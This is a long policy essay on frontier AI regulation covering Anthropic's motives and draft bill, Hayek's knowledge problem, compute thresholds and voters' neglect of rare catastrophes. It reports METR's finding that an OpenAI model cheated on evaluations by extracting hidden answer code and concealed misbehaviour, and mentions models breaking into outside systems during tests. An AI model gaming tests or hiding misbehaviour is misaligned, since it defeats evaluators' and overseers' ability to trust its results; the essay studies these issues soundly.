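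Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that the company had already confidentially submitted draft listing documents. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, which Freedom Bunker calls the largest initial offering on record. Amodei published the second essay 11 days later.

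Some readers took the September essay for marketing, since a product that might take over the internet sounds valuable. According to Freedom Bunker, the listing documents disclosed that four of Anthropic's models had broken into real outside systems during tests. This disclosure is weak evidence that the company was sincere, since securities law requires companies to disclose important risks. The order of events is slightly better evidence, because a company interested only in the sale had less reason to ask for heavier rules once it had the money, though its executives and early investors still care about the share price.

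That price rose by 5% on the day of the second essay, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). If investors had expected the five principles to become law and hurt Anthropic, the price should have fallen. But the shares had been volatile since the listing, and Amodei also wrote in the essay that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and other software companies fell that day. Investors may also have thought that Congress would do nothing.

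Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. One critic replied that the company had missed its schedule and was passing off the delay as restraint. But in late October Anthropic had disclosed in its listing documents that it was delaying training by more than a month to protect the model from theft. It could be sued if that was false, so the security explanation is fairly credible. The delay did not stop Anthropic from selling new models, and it released two on 9 November.

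### Four tests of motive

Nobody can observe a company's motives directly, but its behavior can be evidence of them. If a company wants to keep competitors out of its market rather than make AI safer, we would expect it to avoid rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals, try to escape liability, and propose rules that burden small competitors. We would also expect it to have become interested in safety only once it had a market to protect.

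A rule's effect on a company is hard to judge because a rule that hurts the company may hurt its rivals more. Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model today, an American rival will match it in three months, and each company needs six months to turn one model into the next. Without a waiting period, Anthropic's next model arrives in month 6 and its rival's in month 9. If both must wait three months before they start, the models arrive in months 9 and 12, so Anthropic keeps its lead and both companies spend more slowly. If only a model that advances the frontier triggers the wait, the rival can start immediately, so both models arrive in month 9 and Anthropic loses its lead. Under either version of the rule, a Chinese developer six months behind Anthropic and outside the law would halve the gap.

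Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the wait on itself. That version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it burdens the leading company most, and Anthropic was probably the leader or close to it. Because Anthropic bears this burden alone, the trial is better evidence than a request that Congress burden everyone. But the burden is modest, since 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants in law. Amodei risked a larger burden in June 2025, when he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules that would have spared Anthropic from all of them. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

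Anthropic's public position on liability has changed since September. None of the three steps in the first essay concerned liability, but in November Amodei wrote that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." A company that wanted regulation to shield it from lawsuits would ask for the opposite, such as the legal protection in Dean Ball's certification plan. But Amodei wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, which is roughly what existing law requires, so his position gives up special protection without adding much to companies' existing liability.

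Sources differ on whether Anthropic's proposals would burden small rivals. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP (a count of the calculations used in training) and also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Startups that would struggle with fixed compliance costs would therefore be exempt. Hot Air reports a complaint that Anthropic's sample legislation defines frontier models by the 10^25 figure, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. That definition would cover many smaller developers if the bill dropped the financial conditions, but hardly any if it kept them.

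Even a generous exemption for startups would not answer LeCun's objection, because Meta and the large Chinese developers would not qualify. A rule about misuse can also burden open models more than closed ones, because a developer cannot withdraw a model or repair its safeguards once people have downloaded it. The American Conservative warns of a precedent from the 1930s, when the president of General Electric proposed that government help industries form cartels. His plan applied only to firms with at least 50 employees.

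Amodei does best on the timing of his beliefs. He was publishing research on AI risk in 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic, but his support for slowing down is much more recent. In September he wrote that proposals to pause or slow AI "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. Anthropic was then a smaller company trying to catch up with OpenAI. By the time he changed his mind, the models had become more dangerous and Anthropic had moved to the front, so either concern about risk or commercial interest could explain the change. Campaigners such as Yudkowsky pass this test easily because they have no models to sell.

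### Does the motive matter?

Supporters of regulation can reply that none of this decides whether a rule is good. If a 60-day wait prevents a catastrophe, it does so whether Amodei proposed it out of fear or greed. People can also accept some of a company's proposals and reject others. Mowshowitz, for example, is often scathing about Anthropic but strongly agrees with the November passages on liability and state law.

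The reply is that someone still has to turn the principle into a rule, which means defining a frontier model, deciding who pays the evaluators and choosing what evidence an official needs before blocking a release. Companies know the technology best and will offer drafts, and their motives help predict what those drafts will contain.

Anthropic's own draft bill provides some evidence. The company had been circulating it in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes terms that differ a good deal from the principles Amodei published six weeks later:

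| Detail | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | An agency may block it, following a set procedure |
| Grounds for blocking | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from listed causes | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's capability |
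| Evaluators | Register with the department but need no licence | Work for the government or hold its licence |
| State laws | Overrides some on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | States may go further in most areas |

The draft angered safety campaigners. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft let developers pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Critics also thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July.

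These terms would have made life easier for every frontier company, including Anthropic's largest rivals, and do not look like a barrier to startups. They fit the industry's usual preference for light rules better than they fit Yandle's bootleggers. His theory does help explain Anthropic's response when safety campaigners, whom it relies on to vouch for its proposals, refused to do so. Within days, it promised to rewrite the parts that override state law.

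Anthropic's defence should also appeal to public choice economists. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's dealings with the federal government, as saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Cimino added that the damage thresholds came from California law. Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse the power but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first, because a dangerous model may do irreversible harm while the case is in court. He would let the government block the model at once and have the company challenge the order in court afterwards.

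## Can regulators know enough to set rules for frontier AI?

Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's principles differ over who should stop a dangerous model, but both depend on somebody being able to recognise one. Even if no company had influenced the law and every official were honest, officials would still need to know which models are dangerous and which safeguards work. They would therefore face the knowledge problem, which the economist Friedrich Hayek described in an argument about economic planning. Only some of that argument applies to AI.

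### What Hayek argued

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody has all the knowledge needed to decide how a society should use its resources, because that knowledge exists only in scattered and often contradictory pieces held by different people. If one mind knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, the decision would be a matter of logic.

Hayek meant knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a shipper's knowledge of which freighters will sail half empty or an estate agent's knowledge of openings that will soon be gone. By the time a ministry had collected such facts, many would be out of date. Statistics leave them out entirely, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning the people who have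 it could not write it down.

Prices avoid the problem. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and users all over the world economise on tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any know why it has become scarce.

A faster computer would not help the planner, who lacks the data rather than the means to process them. The Montreal Economic Institute's *Markets and Machines* adds that the knowledge in a price does not exist until people have haggled and traded, so nobody could feed it to a computer beforehand. According to a newspaper report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek, the AI company Thinking Machines cites Hayek to argue that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence", and that a centralised AI would face the same difficulty.

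### From planning to regulating

Hayek defined central planning as the direction of a whole economy by a single plan. An agency that licenses frontier models has a much narrower task. It must judge whether a model is too dangerous to allow, but it doesn't need to know how many models hospitals want or what they should cost. Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, though he pointed out that somebody must then choose them. Whether a model can help a terrorist grow a lethal virus is much closer to a scientific question than to one about local circumstances, such as which ships have spare room.

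The argument keeps some force, because a regulator must weigh a model's dangers against the uses a rule would prevent. Those uses are scattered among millions of people, many of whom have not discovered them yet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* accepts that regulation can solve market failures. But it argues that regulators cannot be sure whether a rule will work, so they rely on rules of thumb, which often lead to too little regulation as well as too much. If so, the knowledge problem is a reason to expect mistakes in both directions, which is a weaker conclusion than many Hayekians draw.

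### Three Hayekian arguments about AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, published by the International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank, makes the bluntest version of this objection. In it, the lawyer Jeffrey Depp asks whether government can regulate AI effectively at all and replies, "The answer is no." He argues that regulators do not know enough to determine what AI should become, and that politics would turn limited oversight into expansive control. Depp's *CFJ Op-Ed*, a summary by his own organisation, is milder. It says he does not want a regulatory vacuum, and it calls for humility and room to experiment. The milder version is easier to defend, because hardly anyone who fears engineered viruses wants officials to determine what AI should become.

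John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, would wait for experience with AI before regulating it. Sooran, in *Cochrane's Law*, quotes him asking whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. Cochrane expects people to discover AI's harms through use and regulate where necessary, as they did with aircraft. In the conclusion of his essay, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he argues that the regulatory state can do nothing about unforeseen consequences. He relies on competition and the rule of law instead. In the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *AI must we act now*, he says that anyone who proposes a rule should first document a market failure. He opposes making developers ask permission before releasing a model, partly because he expects officials to use that power for censorship.

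An aeroplane crash in 1910 killed a few people, and everyone else could learn from it. The comparison with aeroplanes therefore assumes that AI disasters will also be small enough to learn from. Another example in Cochrane's essay weakens his case further. He believes that an engineered virus almost certainly caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and he writes that gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, was what needed regulating. The origin of the virus is disputed, but if Cochrane is right, regulators who waited for experience to justify a rule would have had to wait for the pandemic.

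The Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* goes furthest. It argues that nobody, including the developers, knows what AI will be good for or what could go wrong, and that people can find out only through market experiments. It concludes that governments should keep their general laws against harms such as killing, poisoning and libel, and add nothing. This would rule out even a duty to report test results, although such reports would reduce the ignorance on which the argument is based.

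### A number to stand for danger

A legislator who wants to regulate dangerous models has to specify which models are dangerous, and often nobody knows until a developer has trained or even released them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as the reason governments use training compute as a stand-in for capability and risk. Developers can estimate compute before they start training, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable.

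The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, but his successor revoked the order. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that neither threshold covers inference, the computation a model performs when people use it.

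Developers then changed how they train models. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour and skills. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to post-train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With these methods, developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

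Suppose a model needed 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and 10^24 of post-training under the old method. By Epoch AI's rough ratio, an equally capable model would now need 10^25 plus 10^24, or 1.1 × 10^25 in total. The American order would have covered the first model but not the second. The European rule would still cover both, though it would only just cover the second.

GPT-5 is the best-known case. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone if the old trend had continued. Epoch AI expected compute to start growing again with the next generation. It has, if the complaint about Anthropic's sample bill is right that today's frontier models use about 10^27 FLOP. The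 thresholds may therefore catch the leading models again, but a regulator who relied on them in 2025 could easily have misjudged which model was more capable.

Developers can also stay under the compute thresholds in other ways. Ansari lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including fine-tuning an existing smaller model and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts, which is below both thresholds. Training compute is also hard to define. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into the large model that wrote its training data.

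Governments can revise a compute threshold, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can do so without a full vote of Parliament. But they need to decide what the threshold is for. If it marks a fixed danger, such as the ability to help make a virus, it should fall over time as developers learn to do more with less compute, whereas a threshold that marks the frontier should rise. A rule for the frontier may also delay a fixed danger only briefly. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects any ability that appears at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

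*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari would keep them for deciding which models to examine more closely. That seems right, because testing a harmless model wastes some money, while using a threshold alone to determine which models are legal would ban harmless ones and allow dangerous ones.

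### What the experts can measure

A closer look at a model would have to measure its capabilities directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already base their safety policies on capabilities. Each company names capabilities that trigger stronger security and tighter limits on release, and someone then has to find out whether a model has them.

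In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, counted in the hours a person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

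| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considered none of these figures robust. If a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether Sol needed one would depend on the scoring method. It would be exempt under the standard method but not under the other two.

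METR still judged, from the long-term trend and from other test scores that OpenAI shared, that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Experts can thus know something useful without a reliable number, though an agency defending a blocked release in court would probably want one. METR also depended on OpenAI, which supplied some of the evidence, had to approve the post, and could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

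A model's intentions are even harder to test. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR took some comfort that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says testers cannot determine whether this has happened through an ordinary pre-release evaluation and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

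The knowledge problem here goes beyond the one Hayek described. In his example, a shipper knows about the half-empty freighter even if the ministry does not, whereas perhaps nobody knows what Sol would do with more freedom. That makes a regulator's job harder, but it gives little support to letting developers decide alone, because they lack the knowledge too.

### Dangers without a price

Hayek's remedy for scattered knowledge was the price system. When a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises because people who still want tin bid for it. Supporters of regulation can answer that prices carry little information about a catastrophe nobody can insure against or survive. Suppose two AI companies will earn the same profits if all goes well, but one adds a 1% chance of killing everyone. An investor has no financial reason to pay more for shares in the safer company, because both investments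 pay the same if the disaster never happens, and if it does, nobody will be alive to collect on shares or insurance.

Hayekians can accept this and point out that the regulator has no price to consult either. The economist Don Lavoie, who restated Hayek's argument in the 1980s, complained that advocates of planning had found no workable medium to replace prices. But the passage quoted in Econlib's *Don Lavoie on the Continuing Relevance of the Knowledge Problem* names scientists' journals as another medium for pooling knowledge. Knowledge about AI dangers already spreads through papers, test results and incident reports. A government can require companies to publish more of these without knowing what they will contain.

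Prices work better for small failures than for disasters. If an AI system deletes a customer's database, the customer can switch to a competitor, and the developer loses money. The Hayekian case against regulation is therefore stronger for detailed rules on ordinary products than for rules on disasters that markets cannot price.

### Asking the companies

A few companies hold much of the existing knowledge about frontier models, and a law can order them to disclose it, which would be impossible with the scattered knowledge of Hayek's shippers and estate agents. Developers still leave much undisclosed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an index that scored 14 developers on their openness in 2024. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about safeguards.

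But companies cannot disclose what they do not know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges this, calling developers "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". Developers averaged only 15% for information about the effects of their models in use, and a developer may be unable to track those effects at all if people can download its model. Companies can also more easily capture an agency that learns only from them.

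The report proposes letting many more people test AI models. It argues that thousands of outside researchers would be willing to do so, and that they would notice things a company's own staff miss. Some companies' terms of service forbid such work, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection to do it. A Hayekian should like this proposal because it spreads the testing among many people instead of giving it to one agency.

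Another idea is to have companies reveal what they know through their choices. The blogger aritang summarises a version from a *Wall Street Journal* article by the economist Roland Fryer. A company picks either light rules with full access for an auditor, or secrecy with strict liability for any harm. Suppose the audit costs a safe company $5 million and a dangerous one $200 million, because the auditor exposes the danger. Expected liability is $10 million for the safe company and $100 million for the dangerous one. The safe company chooses the audit and the dangerous one chooses liability, so the regulator learns which is which. This works if the companies know how dangerous they are. A dangerous company that believes it is safe will also choose the audit, and the auditor then has to find a danger the company has missed.

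### Who should wait when nobody knows?

Supporters of regulation can apply the Adam Smith Institute's conclusion to AI developers instead. If nobody knows what a technology will do, and it might kill people who never agreed to the risk, perhaps its builders should hold back. The newsletter *Faster, Please!* describes a calculation by economists that people should accept a risk of extinction from advanced AI only if it is below one in 100,000, assuming they are as risk-averse as research suggests. The forecasters' estimate cited earlier, 0.38% before 2100, is nearly 400 times as high. Ojha, in *Please Look Up*, adds that discovering dangerous behaviour after release has worse consequences as systems become more capable.

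Hayekians answer that people are ignorant of the benefits too, and that a regulator notices the deaths a product causes more readily than the deaths its absence causes. *Law Proofing the Future* cites Adam Thierer's complaint that a precautionary mindset makes innovation less likely because fear of "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" guides policy. Cochrane blames such fears for keeping vitamin-enriched rice from poor children and for worsening climate change by holding back nuclear power.

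If Cochrane is right about the causes, those were terrible mistakes. But a country that banned a crop can still plant it 20 years later, though it cannot restore the sight of children who went blind in the meantime. Extinction cannot be reversed, and the Hayekians' own method of learning, trial and error, works only if people survive the errors. So ignorance is a good reason for caution about systems that might escape human control, but a poor reason to restrict a chatbot that sometimes gives bad legal advice.

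### Does a ban need less knowledge?

To enforce a pause, officials need to know only whether somebody is training a model above the permitted size. They don't have to judge whether a safeguard works, as they would when enforcing a technical standard. People who distrust regulators' competence can therefore prefer a pause to a licensing agency.

Under a pause, someone still has to decide how large a training run to allow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a global "pause button", uses compute thresholds, admits that they measure risk only indirectly, and suggests that an expert panel revise them regularly. A pause therefore has the same weaknesses as those thresholds, but they matter less if the government sets the limit far below the level it fears, because it then needs only a rough guess about the danger. Such a low limit would also prevent some useful models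 from being built, and their value is the kind of thing Hayek thought no central body could know. The limit would have to keep falling as training became more efficient, and might eventually cover computers that ordinary businesses own.

Hayekians also object that a pause prevents the learning that comes from use. METR tested the finished Sol model and learned how it cheats, and OpenAI found other incidents by monitoring how the model behaved inside the company. Neither could have learned this about a model that OpenAI was not allowed to train. Amodei made a similar point about 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. A pause on training would leave existing models in use and let researchers keep studying them, but it would prevent them from learning about the stronger models that people fear.

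In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans suggests a compromise in which small-scale experiments, instead of a pause, let people discover harms while they can still limit the damage. This would work well for a medical chatbot, which one hospital can try before others do, but much less well for a model that might copy itself out of the experiment.

Ending a pause may take more knowledge than starting one. A fixed end date requires no judgement, but developers may be no better prepared when it arrives. If the pause instead lasts until somebody shows that the next model is safe, officials will need better measurements of a model nobody has been allowed to train than METR could make of Sol.

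## Do elections reward protection against rare catastrophes?

Even if officials knew exactly which AI models to stop, and no company influenced them, they would still need a reason to act. A safeguard costs money now and annoys the firms it restrains, and it helps only if it prevents a disaster, which might never have happened anyway. In a democracy, voters are supposed to give officials that reason.

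### What voters can see

Voters have as little reason to study how their government handles frontier AI as Munger's busy citizen has to study a tariff. The economist Anthony Downs made this point about politics in general in 1957. Voters rely on what they learn without trying, such as their pay, the price of food and the news, and none of these shows them a catastrophe that didn't happen.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. A four-year presidential term then has about a 96% chance of passing without one. If a president pays for protection that halves the yearly risk, then out of 100 such terms, 96 would have been quiet anyway, the protection prevents a catastrophe in two, and one happens despite the protection in the other two. Voters can't tell the two terms in which the protection worked from the 96 that would have been quiet anyway, so in 98 terms they see only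 the cost. A president who spends nothing on protection still has a 96% chance of finishing the term without a catastrophe, and can spend the money on something voters notice. Over 50 years, however, a 1% yearly risk amounts to about a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe.

Many of the people protected also have no vote. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if an American law reduces a worldwide danger, most of the people it helps live elsewhere. Others are children or not yet born. Each government is tempted to let another pay for protection that benefits everyone.

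### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with American natural disasters. They distinguished relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. For the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they matched each county's vote with its disaster damage and the federal money it received in the preceding three years. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings.

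| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | Up 0.77 percentage points when spending rises from $1 to $10 per person | None detectable |
| Effect on later damage | None detectable | About $7 less per dollar in one election cycle |

On these figures, a president's party gained one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief.

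Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million and, with damage averaging $47 billion per cycle, prevented $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. They put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, because protections such as levees last longer than one cycle, after allowing for 4% interest and 6% wear each year.

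The $7.37 figure is imprecise. The standard error that Healy and Malhotra report gives a range of about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The figure is also an average for past projects, and the next dollar would probably achieve less if governments deal with the most urgent work first.

Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they began and finished within a single presidential term, so short terms explain less of the lack of reward than one might expect. Voters did not reward larger projects either. Disaster relief won votes when the government paid individuals directly, but not when it paid for collective work such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending is collective, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness that paid them individually. Safety testing of AI models is also collective, because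 it protects everyone without paying individual voters.

Voters may want preparedness even if they don't vote for it. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster relief and preparedness. Among those who received no extra information, the median person gave preparedness about 48%. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government gave it about 3% of what it spent on the two. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more. Having lived through a disaster made no clear difference to how people divided the money.

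Voters pay attention once a disaster has struck. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but reacted far more strongly to how those officials responded. Officials therefore have much more reason to handle a disaster well than to prevent one.

### Dangers that nobody has experienced

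Floods happen often enough for people to learn from them. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener is concerned with disasters too rare to learn from in this way, a problem he calls the "tragedy of the uncommons". The name refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource such as a pasture because each gains by using more of it. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of his lecture, notes that societies can overcome the older tragedy by learning from experience to act together, but rare global catastrophes don't give them that experience.

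Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that this inability to learn is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is. If he is right, Cochrane's advice to wait for experience before regulating AI works worst for the largest dangers. Wiener also thinks the public often worries more than experts do about dangers it has experienced, but less than experts do about rare catastrophes nobody remembers. He doesn't endorse every precaution, because a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

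Some writers blame the neglect of such risks on indifference to future generations, but Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending than governments undertake, even if it counts only people alive today. They reject one common argument from longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great weight in present decisions, as a guide for democratic governments because it would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if people now living had to make extreme sacrifices.

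American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, a figure based largely on the extra pay that workers demand for risky jobs. If a programme reduces the chance that a catastrophe kills all 340 million Americans by one in 100,000, it saves 3,400 lives in expectation, worth $34 billion, counting only Americans alive today. Governments already neglect this danger to the people who elect them, so giving future people a vote would not be enough to fix the problem.

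The figure of one in 100,000 is the weak point, because nobody can directly measure such a small change in risk. A finance ministry could reasonably ask how anyone knows the programme works. But the case for spending nothing has the same problem, because it assumes the benefit is close to zero.

### After a vivid event

Governments can also do too much about a danger. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 1999) describes how fear of a danger can spread whether or not the evidence for it has improved. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and each person who talks about it gives others another example. Those who doubt the danger may keep quiet for fear of seeming callous. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigners who start such cascades sometimes do good. To limit the harm, they propose giving civil servants more protection from public pressure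 and giving the public an easy-to-use scientific database.

Once people are frightened, the odds may stop mattering to them. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report an experiment in which people read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water. They offered to pay about the same to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger. In another experiment, people wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful electric shock as to accept a certain one. Legislators who answer to such voters can easily spend too much on a small danger.

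Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, points out that people who ignore probabilities may also treat a real risk as if it did not exist. The same people can therefore neglect a risk or overreact to it, depending mainly on recent events. They are likely to neglect it when nobody remembers an example and the victims are only a statistic. They are likely to overreact just after a disaster with pictures, identifiable victims and someone to blame, especially if a simple ban is available and its drawbacks are hard to see.

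After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government spent more on preparing for terrorism and less on preparing for natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on natural disaster preparedness fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. Total preparedness spending rose to $3.55 per person because of grants to fire departments, which were mostly intended for terrorism. The government had prepared for a repeat of the last disaster when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005.

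Attention then fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern, though the two questions differed, which may explain some of the drop. Attention had also faded after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began improving the city's levees after that storm and planned to finish in 1978, but the work was still incomplete when Katrina hit in 2005.

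### AI and the voters

Public opinion seems to favour regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical policies that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. They chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as those on the other two questions. The preference for safety was especially strong in Britain, Germany and the United States. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation.

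If Wiener is right, we would expect the public to be less worried than this. But the policies concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the survey is weak evidence about extinction or loss of control. The policies were also imaginary, so respondents' choices had no consequences for them. Bechtel and Mannino's respondents also wanted far more preparedness than their government was buying, and American elections had done little to close that gap. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, much education and professional or managerial jobs cared less strongly about putting safety first. This is a further obstacle, because most legislators come from that group.

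The midterm elections of November 2026 are weak evidence of how much voters care about AI. Democrats won control of Congress in what ot.gr (2026), a Greek financial news site, calls a "blue wave". The site presents Amodei's five principles as a possible basis for legislation under the new Congress, which takes over in January. The change may well improve the chances of an AI bill. But midterms usually go against the president's party, and voters have to weigh prices, immigration and AI together when they choose a candidate. To show that AI affected votes, researchers would have to compare candidates who differed on AI but were otherwise similar.

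Even a popular policy can be underfunded. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips. The controls, introduced in October 2022, often won support from both parties in Congress. Yet when Ball wrote in early 2025, the agency was still short of funds and used outdated computer systems, and a senator had warned of a possible 10.5% cut. A later Congress can restore a budget, so this is evidence about only one period. The example does fit the pattern in disaster spending, since a legislator can announce a tough line on China but gets little credit for paying inspectors.

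The AI incidents that alarmed experts in the summer of 2026 mostly involved computers breaking into other computers, which is hard to photograph, so neglect seems more likely for now. The first AI accident to kill many identifiable people could change that within days, but legislators would then probably try to prevent a repeat of that accident. If a chatbot had helped a poisoner, for example, they might ban chatbots from discussing chemistry and do nothing about the theft of more dangerous models.

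### The retiring farmer

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, argues that private firms look further ahead than politicians because the price of an asset reflects the income it will earn in future. His example is a farmer close to retirement, who won't be there for later harvests but still has reason to care for the soil because he wants to sell the farm.

Suppose the farm earns $50,000 a year and interest rates are 5%, so a buyer would pay about $1 million for it. By neglecting the soil in his last season before selling, the farmer could save $30,000, but every later harvest would bring in $5,000 less. A buyer who noticed would pay $100,000 less, so the farmer would lose $70,000 overall. A politician about to leave office can't sell a share in the safer country he has created.

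This is a good argument about soil, and about any AI failure that would drive away a company's customers. But it requires buyers who can see the damage, and investors will struggle to see dangers in AI models that METR's testers cannot measure reliably. It also depends on how much of the harm falls on people other than the owners.

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $30 billion by skipping safety work. If skipping it creates a 5% chance of ruining the company, the owners lose $50 billion in expectation and should refuse. If the chance is 1%, they lose only $10 billion in expectation and should go ahead. They have the same financial reason to go ahead if the disaster would also kill a million strangers, unless somebody can make them pay for the deaths. At $10 million per death, a 1% chance of the disaster imposes an expected loss of $100 billion on those strangers,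 which the share price leaves out.

If the disaster would kill everyone, the share price stops working even as a warning to owners, because nobody would be left to profit from holding the safer company's shares. Fear of extinction could still lower share prices, because people who doubt they have a future save less. But it would lower the price of every lasting asset, including the farmer's land, and a careful AI company's shares would fall as much as a reckless one's.

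Executives and politicians both have a personal reason for caution because they don't want to die, but that reason doesn't come from asset prices or elections. The executives' company also collects the $30 billion if all goes well. Tabarrok's argument therefore gives no reason to trust companies over governments with a danger of this kind, though it remains a fair point about smaller dangers.

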